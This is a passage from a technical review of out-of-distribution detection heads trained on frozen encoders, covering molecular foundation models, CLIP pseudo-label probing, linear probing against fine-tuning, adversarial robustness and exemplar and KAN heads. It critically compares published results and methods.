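With no evidence either way, this is one half. An extra penalty discourages evidence for the wrong answer. Hölle and colleagues found that the new head was less prone to overconfident extrapolation in a one-dimensional test with two Gaussians, much like the example above, and that it consistently beat the standard version on five driving benchmarks. However, the loss applies only at training points, so nothing directly stops e_in from growing large in a region that has none.

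A linear output accepts every input on one side of a boundary, however far away. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a radial output, exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), where φ is the trained network. An input then counts as familiar only if φ maps it close to the origin. In the one-dimensional example, a radial head with φ(z) = az, for some constant a, would flag −6 as well as 4.

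On a task in which one class of images is normal and all others are anomalies, the radial output did better than the linear one when there were very few training outliers, fewer than about 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. The linear output's performance can depend heavily on which outlier is used for training. In a search for the best and worst single training outlier on ten ImageNet classes, its average AUROC was 0.755 with the best image and 0.263 with the worst, which is well below chance.

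The geometric concern mattered much less with more outliers than Liznerski and colleagues had expected. About 256 random web images were enough for the ordinary binary classifier to beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet. With the full outlier set, it scored 0.977 and the radial version scored 0.973. Random photographs were of little use for finding defects in manufactured parts, where the ordinary classifier scored about 0.66, the radial version about 0.70, and specialised methods about 0.99.

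Every layer of these classifiers was trained, so the features could change until a flat boundary worked. A linear head on a frozen encoder has to use the features as they are. One safeguard that takes little compute is to run a closed-form score beside the head and flag any input that either of them rejects. In the one-dimensional example, the Mahalanobis distance would then catch the outlier at −6. Using both scores adds false alarms. If each rejects 5% of ID inputs, the pair can reject up to 10%.

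## A head for molecular models trained on pairs

Cross-entropy trains a head on one input at a time, but AUROC depends on how the head ranks pairs of inputs. In *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a score head on pairs, using a frozen encoder of molecules. Like Fort and colleagues' head, it learns from known outliers. Its AUROC is close to 1 on several tests, probably more because it trains on known outliers than because it trains on pairs.

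### What the encoders encode

A molecular foundation model is a network pretrained on a large collection of molecules so that its features can be used for many later prediction tasks. He et al. use two of them, MiniMol and Uni-Mol, and take 512 numbers per molecule from each.

MiniMol (Kläser, Banaszewski and colleagues, 2024) has about 10 million parameters and treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each atom starts with a vector that records its chemistry and its place in the graph. Each of 16 layers then updates this vector using the neighbouring atoms and the bonds to them, so it gradually takes in more of the molecule. Pooling the atoms' vectors gives one feature vector for the whole molecule. Pretraining fitted the network to about 3,300 kinds of label, from calculated quantum properties to measured effects on living cells, on some 6 million molecules.

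Uni-Mol takes a molecule's three-dimensional shape as input. According to *MUBen* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates for molecular models, Uni-Mol was pretrained on 209 million such shapes. It learned to fill in masked atoms with random noise added to the coordinates.

### Why a confident error is costly

These models are often used for virtual screening, in which a model predicts which compounds in a large library will bind to a target protein, and chemists make and test only the most promising ones. If the model is confident and wrong about an unfamiliar compound, the laboratory pays to make and test it before anyone finds out. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that developing a new drug takes nearly a decade and costs about $3 billion, and that about 90% of experimental drugs fail during development.

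Ji and colleagues also measured how much worse predictions get on unfamiliar molecules. They trained a classifier to tell active compounds from inactive ones and tested it on three kinds of shift. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks active compounds above inactive ones, fell from 0.924 to 0.675 on molecules of unfamiliar size, from 0.872 to 0.695 on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds (structural cores), and from 0.896 to 0.720 on molecules from unfamiliar assays (laboratory experiments that measure activity).

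He et al. call such confident errors "chemical hallucination". They also mention activity cliffs, where a small change to a molecule removes most of its activity. An OOD detector is unlikely to help with those, since the changed molecule looks almost the same as the familiar one.

### The head and its training

All the encoder's weights stay frozen. The head is a small neural network that narrows the 512 features to 256 numbers, then to 128, then to a single score. It has 164,353 trainable parameters, under 2% of MiniMol's size. Unlike a linear head, it can learn a curved boundary between ID and OOD features.

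Each training batch contains equal numbers of ID and OOD molecules. The head scores them all, and the loss uses the differences between ID and OOD scores within the batch. If every ID molecule in a batch of 512 meets every OOD one, the batch supplies 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs for the price of 512 passes through the head. He and colleagues' score rises with unfamiliarity. With the sign flipped, so that higher means more familiar, the loss is

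L = average over pairs of log(1 + exp(−β [S(z_in) − S(z_out)]))

where β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a given difference. Adding the same constant to every score leaves L unchanged, so He and colleagues add a small penalty, with weight λ, on the squared scores to stop them drifting.

They present this as a form of preference optimisation, modelled on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers of which one is preferred. Here the "preferred" molecule in each pair is the one from the ID set, not one that anybody judged to be better, so this is a much older kind of ranking loss. *BPR* (2012), which introduced a method for recommending products, already used the same logistic function of a score difference and compared it with AUROC.

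Training runs for up to 500 epochs. With a training set of 4,000 molecules, the head performs about two trillion arithmetic operations over that run, which takes minutes rather than hours on an ordinary processor. He and colleagues give no running times, but Kläser and colleagues needed one to ten minutes on a CPU to train comparable heads on stored MiniMol features.

### From AUROC to a smooth loss

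The margin, m, is the difference S(z_in) − S(z_out). AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs with a positive margin, so maximising it means minimising the share with a negative margin. Each pair's contribution is a step function of m, equal to 1 if the pair is misranked and 0 otherwise. The function is flat on both sides of the step, so a small change to the head's weights usually changes nothing, and gradient descent gets a zero gradient. Gao and Zhou (2012) note in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that optimising the step function directly often leads to NP-hard problems.

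The usual remedy, which the survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) sets out for a range of functions, is to replace the step with a smooth curve. The logistic curve log(1 + e^(−βm)) is large for badly misranked pairs and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Divided by log 2, it equals 1 at m = 0 and lies above the step everywhere. Averaging over all pairs gives

1 − AUROC ≤ L / log 2

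so a low enough loss guarantees a high AUROC.

In the earlier toy example, the ID inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the OOD inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The only misranked pair is the ID input at 0.4 and the OOD input at 0.6. The table shows what happens as training raises that ID input's score, with β = 10 to suit scores on this scale.

| Score of the third ID input | AUROC | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
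| 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.329 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.209 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.101 |

Moving from 0.40 to 0.50 leaves the pair in the wrong order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the loss falls by a third, and gradient descent can follow that decrease. At a loss of 0.101, the bound guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.85, and the actual value is 1.

The slope of the curve also determines which pairs matter most. Its size is β / (1 + e^(βm)), so at the start the misranked pair affects the scores almost a thousand times as strongly as the pair with the widest margin, whose scores are 0.9 and 0.2. He and colleagues stress this focus on hard pairs, but at their setting of β = 0.1 it is mild. On three test splits, misranked pairs received on average only 15% to 32% more weight than correctly ranked ones.

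### How different is this from cross-entropy?

A smooth substitute could still have its minimum at the wrong ranking, so it matters what a perfectly trained head would compute. Take two molecules with features z and z′, and let π and π′ be their probabilities of being ID. Up to a constant factor, the expected loss for the pair is

π(1 − π′) log(1 + e^(−βm)) + π′(1 − π) log(1 + e^(βm))

where m is now S(z) − S(z′). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best margin:

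βm = log[π / (1 − π)] − log[π′ / (1 − π′)]

One function achieves this for every pair at once: S(z) = (1/β) log[π / (1 − π)], plus any constant. Gao and Zhou prove that, in general, minimising the pairwise logistic loss leads to the best possible AUROC as data and model capacity grow. The pairwise hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), lacks this guarantee. For any pair whose order is uncertain, its best margin is exactly 1 in favour of the input more likely to be ID. If three such inputs are ranked by how likely they are to be ID, a gap of 1 between each neighbouring pair makes the gap between the first and last 2, so no set of scores can give all three pairs their best margin.

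He and colleagues argue that training on single inputs is a poor match for AUROC because it aims at calibrated scores instead of a ranking. Their own optimum weakens this argument. The binary discriminator described earlier, trained with cross-entropy, also has π as its best output, so its best score before the final sigmoid is log[π / (1 − π)]. This is the same as the pairwise optimum apart from scale and a constant, so both perfect heads rank inputs by the same density ratio. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, proves that for imperfect heads, the closer a model comes to the lowest possible logistic loss on single inputs, the tighter the limit on how far its ranking can be from the best one.

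With limited data, cross-entropy and the pairwise loss can still produce different heads. Only cross-entropy penalises scores that are too high or too low overall, but a head can correct this with the single bias in its last layer. With equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, there is little reason to expect a large difference.

The evidence that training on pairs helps is a single plot from He and colleagues, made on a split by scaffold. In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores overlap heavily for two heads trained on single molecules, but separate well for a head trained on pairs. That pairwise head uses the hinge loss, not the logistic loss they recommend. They do not report AUROC for a cross-entropy head across their benchmarks, so it is unclear how much the pairs contribute.

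### Three kinds of shift

He and colleagues take their test molecules from two benchmarks. The EC50 and IC50 sets, named after two standard measures of potency, come from DrugOOD, which Ji and colleagues built from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity. The HIV, PCBA and ZINC sets come from *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that take graphs as input. HIV records whether a molecule stops the virus replicating, PCBA covers 128 laboratory assays, and ZINC concerns solubility.

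Both benchmarks group molecules by a property such as size or scaffold, sort the groups and put different groups in the training and test sets. The ID and OOD molecules for each test therefore differ in one chosen property. He et al. train on 2,000 ID and 2,000 OOD molecules from each DrugOOD set, and on 5,000 of each from every other set.

The baselines use a small classifier trained on the same frozen features to predict the measured property. Maximum softmax probability uses the classifier's output, while the Mahalanobis distance, k-nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor use its last hidden layer. The local outlier factor compares the density of stored examples around an input with the density around that input's neighbours. AUROCs are for MiniMol except in the last column.

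| Test | Max. softmax | Mahalanobis | k-nearest neighbours | Local outlier factor | Trained head | Trained head, Uni-Mol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, EC50 | 0.449 | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size, IC50 | 0.515 | 0.751 | 0.765 | 0.745 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Size, HIV | 0.194 | 0.918 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size, PCBA | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.527 | 0.687 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
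| Size, ZINC | 0.398 | 0.593 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Scaffold, EC50 | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| Scaffold, IC50 | 0.574 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.625 | 0.983 | 0.977 |
| Scaffold, HIV | 0.408 | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.777 | 0.728 |
| Scaffold, PCBA | 0.632 | 0.564 | 0.459 | 0.564 | 0.924 | 0.875 |
| Scaffold, ZINC | 0.359 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.614 | 0.549 |
| Assay, EC50 | 0.420 | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.537 | 0.711 | 0.650 |
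| Assay, IC50 | 0.600 | 0.516 | 0.502 | 0.564 | 0.660 | 0.640 |

Energy and ODIN, a variant of maximum softmax probability, raise the best MiniMol baseline by at most 0.014 on any row.

The head separates ID from OOD molecules almost perfectly when the two groups differ in size, but so does counting atoms, which needs no encoder. In DrugOOD, the ID molecules are larger, so flagging any molecule with few atoms would score 1.000. The head's results show that atom count can be recovered from the frozen features, and the head learns from the training outliers whether to flag small or large molecules. A molecule larger than any in the ID set would also be OOD, but a head trained only on small outliers might rank it as very familiar, as the linear head did with the outlier at −6.

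The gains on the scaffold splits are more interesting, because no single count identifies the out-of-distribution molecules. On the IC50 set, the head reaches an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.655 for the best baseline, and an FPR95 of 8.4%. However, Ji and colleagues order their scaffolds by molecular size before dividing them, so size may explain part of the success on EC50 and IC50. The head does less well on the HIV scaffolds.

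On ZINC's scaffolds, the head does worse than the Mahalanobis distance, even with 5,000 training outliers, and the gap is wider with Uni-Mol (0.549 against 0.643). If the training and test outliers come from the same distribution, no other score should beat an ideal head. Either the head failed to learn the density ratio or the test outliers differ from the training ones. He and colleagues do not investigate this, and they describe the method as ahead on every dataset.

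**Assay.** The head is only modestly better than the baselines on this shift. The encoder receives a molecule's structure and nothing about the experiment, and one molecule can appear in several assays. DrugOOD assigns assays that tested many molecules to the ID set and those that tested few to the OOD set, so a head can detect the shift only to the extent that large and small assays tend to test different kinds of molecule. Detecting this shift is as important as detecting new scaffolds, because Ji and colleagues' activity classifier lost as much AUROC on new assays as on new scaffolds.

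The abstract's best assay result, a 24.3% improvement, is a relative gain from 0.572 to 0.711. He and colleagues write that FPR95 on assay splits drops below 0.20, but it is between 0.82 and 0.89 in their own results. At the FPR95 threshold, the detector misses more than four-fifths of the molecules from new assays.

### What the ablations cover

He and colleagues varied β and λ on the EC50 set. In theory β only rescales the optimal scores, but in practice it also changes the gradients and how strongly large scores are penalized. Scaffold detection was best at β = 5, with an AUROC of about 0.953, and assay detection was best at β = 0.5. Size detection hardly depended on β. The main results report a higher scaffold AUROC of 0.970 with β = 0.1, so some other setting must have differed between the runs. A penalty weight of 0.05 worked best for scaffolds, while much larger weights worsened detection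 on every shift.

They did not vary the head's size or depth, so it is unknown whether a linear head with 513 parameters would do as well as the network with 164,353. For molecule size, it seems quite likely to.

### Outliers of one kind

In every experiment, the training and test outliers come from the same kind of split of the same dataset, so no head is tested on a kind of shift it wasn't trained on. For example, a head tested on unfamiliar scaffolds has trained on thousands of molecules that the same scaffold split labels OOD. He and colleagues do not specify whether the test outliers have different scaffolds from the training outliers, which would affect how much generalisation the results demonstrate.

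That test would take little work because the EC50 set has all three splits. Training a head on each split and testing it on all three kinds of outlier would give a three-by-three table of AUROCs. The diagonal would repeat the published results. The other six entries would show whether a head trained on small molecules also detects strange scaffolds, or whether a laboratory needs a new set of outliers for each shift it wants to catch. The test would have to account for the overlap between size and scaffold.

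None of the baselines used outliers. They did use property labels, which the head does not need, but those labels don't identify unfamiliar molecules. The comparison therefore changes the loss, the network and the training data all at once. Fort and colleagues beat the Mahalanobis distance with a few outliers and ordinary cross-entropy, so a large gain from thousands of outliers is not surprising.

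The distance baselines are also at a disadvantage because they use the 64 numbers in the property classifier's last hidden layer, not the encoder's 512 features. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that information useless to a classifier can be valuable for detection, so this layer may have discarded some of what the distances needed. Running the baselines on the original features would have been a fairer test of what the trained head adds. He and colleagues also left out detectors designed for molecules, because they aimed to improve existing foundation models, not to beat specialised methods.

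Simple chemical descriptors would be another useful comparison. Wijaya and Babaei, in *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, compared frozen features from three foundation models with Morgan fingerprints, which record a molecule's small substructures. On nine property-prediction tasks, the fingerprints did better at every training size from 10 to 1,000 molecules. Predicting a property differs from detecting a shift, but a head on fingerprints would need no pretrained encoder.

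The encoders may also have been pretrained on the molecules that these tests treat as unfamiliar. MiniMol's pretraining data include about 1.5 million molecules from PCBA, which is also one of the test sources. Kläser and colleagues removed the test molecules of a different benchmark from that data, but not those of GOOD. *MUBen* lists ChEMBL and a ZINC database among Uni-Mol's pretraining sources, and DrugOOD and the ZINC test draw on these databases. "OOD" in these experiments means outside the ID half of a split, and a molecule of a type absent from pretraining could be harder to detect.

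Finally, the experiments measure whether the head distinguishes molecules from the two sides of a split. They do not test whether the molecules it flags are the ones whose activity a model predicts wrongly, which a chemist choosing what to synthesise would need to know.

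## A linear classifier on CLIP features

Both heads described so far learn from known outliers, which many teams don't have. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) trains a head that needs only ID images and their class names.

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Training moved each image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from the vectors of other captions, so the vector for a photograph of a dog ends up close to the vector for the phrase "a photo of a dog".

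CLIP can therefore classify images without further training by comparing them with the class names, as in Fort and colleagues' test above. This is called zero-shot classification. In 2022, Ming and colleagues proposed using the highest softmax probability from this classification as an OOD score, and this was the main baseline.

### Pseudo-label probing

Adaloglou and colleagues use the zero-shot classifier to label training data. Their method, pseudo-label probing, has five steps:

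1. Pass each class name through CLIP's text encoder to get one text vector per class.
2. Pass each ID training image through the frozen image encoder and store its features.
3. Give each image the label of the most similar text vector. This is its pseudo-label.
4. Train a linear layer to predict the pseudo-labels from the stored features.
5. At test time, compute an OOD score from the linear layer's outputs.

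Some pseudo-labels are wrong. If a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.31 with "fox" and 0.29 with "dog", the head trains on it as a fox. With the largest CLIP model, the head was still 0.5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet test images than the text vectors that had labelled its training data. With two smaller models it was less accurate, probably because more of their pseudo-labels were wrong.

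The loss in step 4 depends only on how well the head predicts the class. No training image is treated as unfamiliar, and the OOD score isn't used in training. The score works to the extent that unfamiliar images happen to match every class poorly.

Adaloglou and colleagues compute the score in two ways. One is negative energy. The other is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class mean:

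S(z) = −min_c [(z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The subtraction discounts deviations that make an image unusual in general but are weak evidence of whether it belongs to a known class. The formula also works directly on the encoder's features, without a head.

Step 2 takes most of the compute. The largest model, ViT-G, has 1.8 billion parameters and processes 78 images per second on one GPU, so one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about four and a half hours. Full fine-tuning would repeat that pass in every epoch, along with a backward pass that takes even more compute.

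### How much the head adds

The study first measured nearest-neighbour detection, without a trained head, on 25 pretrained encoders. The CLIP models that classified the ID data more accurately were usually better detectors too, with an R² of at least 0.92 between accuracy and detection performance on each of four pairs of datasets.

Adaloglou and colleagues then tested pseudo-label probing with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and five OOD sets. One of these, NINCO, has 5,879 images that people checked by eye to exclude ImageNet classes. On ViT-G, the average AUROC over the five sets was 0.889 with the zero-shot score and 0.923 with the head and energy score. On ViT-B, the smallest model, the gain was only from 0.840 to 0.850. On a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the head did worse than the zero-shot score with both ViT-B and ViT-L, the next size up.

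These comparisons both change the score and add a head. More detailed results for ViT-G help separate the two effects. Each column lists the ID data first and the OOD data second.

| Score | ID information used | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ImageNet-O | ImageNet, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, no head | Images | 0.876 | 0.982 | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| Zero-shot softmax, no head | Class names | 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.881 | 0.834 |
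| Head, softmax | Images, class names | 0.927 | 0.979 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Head, energy | Images, class names | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis, no head | Images, labels | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.815 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, no head | Images, labels | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.924 | 0.893 |
| Head, energy | Images, labels | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.929 | 0.904 |

The trained head and the zero-shot classifier perform almost equally on average when both use softmax as the score, with each ahead on two tests. Nearly all of the head's gain appears when energy replaces softmax. Adaloglou and colleagues do not report an energy score computed from the zero-shot similarities, so it is unclear whether the gain requires a trained head.

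The last three rows compare the trained head with closed-form scores. When true labels are available, the relative Mahalanobis distance needs no gradient training and is on average only 0.005 behind the trained head. Replacing the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the relative one adds 0.108, more than twenty times that gap. When only class names are available, the natural comparison would be the relative distance on the raw features, with images grouped by pseudo-label, but this is also missing from the results.

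Later work on CLIP has mostly stopped using the linear layer. The survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, describes many methods that change the text inputs instead. Some replace the wording of the prompts with trained continuous vectors, and others add many "negative labels", which are names of things outside the ID classes.

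### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

Training a linear layer on frozen features is called linear probing. Adaloglou and colleagues compared probes trained on ImageNet's true labels with publicly available CLIP models whose encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROC over five OOD sets.

| Encoder | Fine-tuned, softmax | Linear probe, energy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.833 | 0.883 |
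| ViT-L | 0.857 | 0.914 |
| ViT-H | 0.861 | 0.934 |

The probe beats the fine-tuned model by 0.073 on ViT-H, but part of that margin may come from the score, since energy also beat softmax on the ViT-G probe. Places, one of the five sets, is also a weak test because almost 60% of it overlaps with ImageNet's classes. Adaloglou and colleagues had dropped it from their test of pseudo-label probing for that reason. On NINCO, which has no overlap, the probe leads by 0.059 on ViT-H, but the fine-tuned model is slightly ahead on ViT-B.

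A second comparison uses the same score, energy, for both the probes and the fine-tuned models, with three encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On NINCO, the probes reached between 0.952 and 0.959, and the fine-tuned models between 0.888 and 0.929.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions or labels. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD sets. The paper also found that CLIP is no longer the obvious choice of frozen encoder. With nearest neighbours and no further training, DINOv2 averaged an FPR95 of 29.3% on the four sets, against 54.2% for SigCLIP, a later CLIP-type model.

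### Why fine-tuning can damage features

*Fine-tuning* changes the features of some inputs and not others, and the head then adapts to the changed ones. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses the problem for classification accuracy under distribution shift, but the mechanism matters for detection too. It is easiest to see in a linear model, with features z = Bx and output vᵀz. For a training input x with target y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

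2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

Each training step therefore changes B by a multiple of v xᵀ. If a new input x′ is orthogonal to every training input, then xᵀx′ = 0 and its features Bx′ don't change. The features of the training inputs do change, however, and training adjusts v to fit them. The adjusted v is then applied to the new input's unchanged features, which it no longer fits. A linear probe avoids this mismatch because B never changes.

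The paper proves that, with good pretrained features, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on directions outside the span of the training data. As a remedy, it proposes training the linear head before fine-tuning. The gradient is proportional to the error, so fine-tuning changes the encoder less when the head already fits the data. In experiments, this improved accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data.

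Fine-tuning probably hurts detection in another way. A classification loss doesn't train the encoder to preserve the kind of information that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useless to a classifier but valuable for detection. If fine-tuning shrinks the feature differences that carry this information, an unfamiliar image can end up among the ID features.

Fine-tuning helps when the pretrained features lack something the task needs. On CIFAR's low-resolution images, fine-tuned models beat the probes in four of Adaloglou and colleagues' six comparisons. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a fine-tuned ViT-L scored 0.979 and the probe scored 0.898, though the fine-tuned model used the Mahalanobis distance and the probe used energy. Fort and colleagues' results with known outliers also favoured fine-tuning on this pair.

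Medical images can be even further from an encoder's pretraining data. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing had the lowest validation AUC of all the adaptation strategies, at 0.595. This AUC measures classification, but a probe that barely separates the ID classes is a poor basis for an OOD score. For language models, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on ID text improved OOD detection. Generative fine-tuning generalised best, which the survey attributes to its similarity to pretraining.

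Some recent methods try to get the benefits of both original and adapted CLIP features. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) adapts CLIP but keeps the original image and text vectors as fixed reference points. Its score is the sum of four similarities, one for each pairing of an original or adapted image vector with an original or adapted text vector. Versions without the two mixed pairs were the most vulnerable to distribution shift. The similarity between the adapted vectors alone cannot measure how far an input has drifted from CLIP's original features.

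### Deliberately manipulated images

An encoder that does well on natural photographs can still fail on images altered to fool it. Adaloglou and colleagues imperceptibly altered 1,000 CIFAR-10 images so that a detector with CIFAR-100 as its ID data would accept them. On ViT-G, AUROC fell to about chance, from 0.876 to 0.503 for nearest neighbours and from 0.942 to 0.495 for the zero-shot score. The researchers did not test the trained head, but it would probably have failed too, since the manipulation affects the features the head takes as input.

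Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, ask whether several scores together are harder to fool than one. They work with four frozen ImageNet classifiers, none of them a CLIP model, and combine three signals without training a head:

- **Energy**, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data.
- **Fragility**, an estimate of how little the features would have to move for the top class to lose its lead.
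- **Consistency**, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

Each signal is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID data, with higher values for more unusual inputs. A signal that exceeds its normal range then gets extra weight. If the normal range ends at κ_j for signal s_j, the weight is proportional to

exp(max(0, s_j − κ_j) / 0.6)

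Suppose the three signals are 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, with limits of 1.28, 0.52 and 0.52. The second signal gets about 97% of the weight, so the combined score is 2.9. A plain average would be only 1.1.

The test data were ImageNet images altered to make the classifier mislabel them, and the detector had to tell them from unaltered ones. This is a different problem from Adaloglou and colleagues' test, in which the altered images were OOD to begin with. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, TriScore had a higher AUROC than all 15 existing scores on every classifier, but the margins were small:

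| Classifier | TriScore | Best existing score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.621 | 0.604 |
| RegNet | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.631 | 0.620 |
| Swin-T | 0.659 | 0.654 |

Even the best of these detectors ranks more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly. On ordinary OOD images, TriScore averaged 0.827, and seven of the 15 existing scores did better. Much of its advantage under attack seems to come from combining scores in general. A combination of three existing scores, including nearest neighbours, averaged 0.668 against TriScore's 0.658. However, that combination has to store and search the features of all 1.28 million training images.

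The attacks in this test were non-adaptive, which means they were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. Gursoy and Mansard also tried attacks that took TriScore into account. At a threshold that flags 5% of ID images, between 86% and 99% of the altered images, depending on the classifier, were misclassified and undetected. They state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. Its results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

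### Exemplar heads

A linear layer is only one way to classify frozen features. Mannix and Bondell (2023), in *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, classify an image by comparing it with exemplars, a few training images chosen to represent the rest. They group the frozen DINOv2 features into clusters and take the image nearest the centre of each. A small three-layer network, the head, then maps every image to a new vector u of length 1. The probability of class c is

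P(c | u) = Σ_{i in class c} exp(u · e_i / τ) / Σ_i exp(u · e_i / τ)

where e_i is the new vector of exemplar i and τ is a temperature. Training minimises cross-entropy, so this head also learns to classify, and the OOD score is again a by-product. It is the similarity between u and its nearest neighbour, either among all the training images or among the exemplars alone.

The table compares near-OOD AUROC with this head, with no head, and with two earlier methods, CIDER and PALM, which pull each class into tight clusters. Every row uses the same encoder.

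| Head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.863 |
| CIDER | 0.924 | 0.765 | 0.867 |
| PALM | 0.943 | 0.864 | 0.891 |
| Exemplar head, all training images | 0.954 | 0.949 | 0.907 |
| Exemplar head, exemplars only | 0.944 | 0.955 | 0.914 |

The exemplar head clearly improves on the bare features for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but not for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, CIDER's AUROC is 0.134 lower than with no head, so a trained head can discard useful information even when the encoder is frozen.

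Using exemplars alone also makes detection much faster. For CIFAR-10, comparing an image with 40 exemplars takes 0.0002 milliseconds, while comparing it with all 50,000 training images takes 0.15 milliseconds. The classifier already makes those 40 comparisons. Mannix and Bondell did not include a linear head, so the gain could come from the exemplars or from the extra layers. They expect their head to fail on problems where a linear head fails, because both depend on the same frozen features.

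### KAN heads in continual learning

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear head with one based on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn the shape of their activation functions. In continual learning, classes arrive in batches called tasks. In this paper, the model keeps no data from earlier tasks, and the OOD images come from the next task, whose classes it has not yet learned.

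The KAN head replaces each feature with several numbers, one for each of a row of bell-shaped curves, and then applies a linear layer. A curve centred at c_i with width σ responds to a feature value t with

exp(−(t − c_i)² / 2σ²)

In principle this suits OOD detection, because a value far from every curve produces almost no response, whereas in a linear head some logit keeps rising as the value becomes more extreme.

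The encoder's weights are frozen, but training also updates prompts, which are small sets of vectors that steer the encoder towards each task. The features reaching the head can therefore change during training, so this is not a comparison of heads on fixed features.

On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the KAN head raised average AUROC from 0.788 to 0.820. It also raised classification accuracy from 68.0% to 78.4%, so some of the improvement in detection may come from forgetting less about earlier classes. An ordinary multilayer network with about as many parameters reached an AUROC of only 0.712, so the KAN head's size does not explain its gain.

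The advantage was less consistent on other data. On CIFAR-100, the linear head was better with five or ten tasks (0.907 against 0.897, and 0.893 against 0.883), and the KAN head was slightly better with twenty. Results on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, were also mixed. A version of the KAN head with narrower curves for older tasks did better than the standard one in most settings.

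The choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of head. With five tasks on CUB-200, replacing the linear head with a KAN head raised AUROC from 0.793 to 0.835 when both used maximum softmax probability. Keeping the linear head and using its largest logit as the score instead gave 0.842.

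## Energy and reconstruction heads trained only on familiar data

A linear classifier on CLIP features can be trained without outliers, but it learns to classify, and detection is only a by-product. Energy and reconstruction heads learn directly where the in-distribution features lie. An energy head estimates the features' density, and a reconstruction head learns to rebuild them from a compressed copy.

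### Correcting a Gaussian

The Mahalanobis distance with class labels models the features of each class as a Gaussian. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the Gaussians and train a network to correct them. Although the paper is dated 2024, they presented the work at a 2022 workshop under the name *HEAT*, before their longer 2023 paper, *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The longer paper treats the Gaussian mixture as one example of a density estimate that a network can correct.

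The starting point is a mixture with one Gaussian per class:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, C)

Here π_c is the share of ID examples in class c, μ_c is the class mean and C is the shared covariance matrix. The corrected density and the score are

p(z) ∝ exp(−E(z)) q(z), with S(z) = log q(z) − E(z)

where E(z), the energy, is the output of the trained network. It does not come from the classifier's logits, as Liu and colleagues' energy score does. The density also has a normalising constant, which nobody can compute in 512 dimensions, but it is the same for every input and so doesn't affect the ranking.

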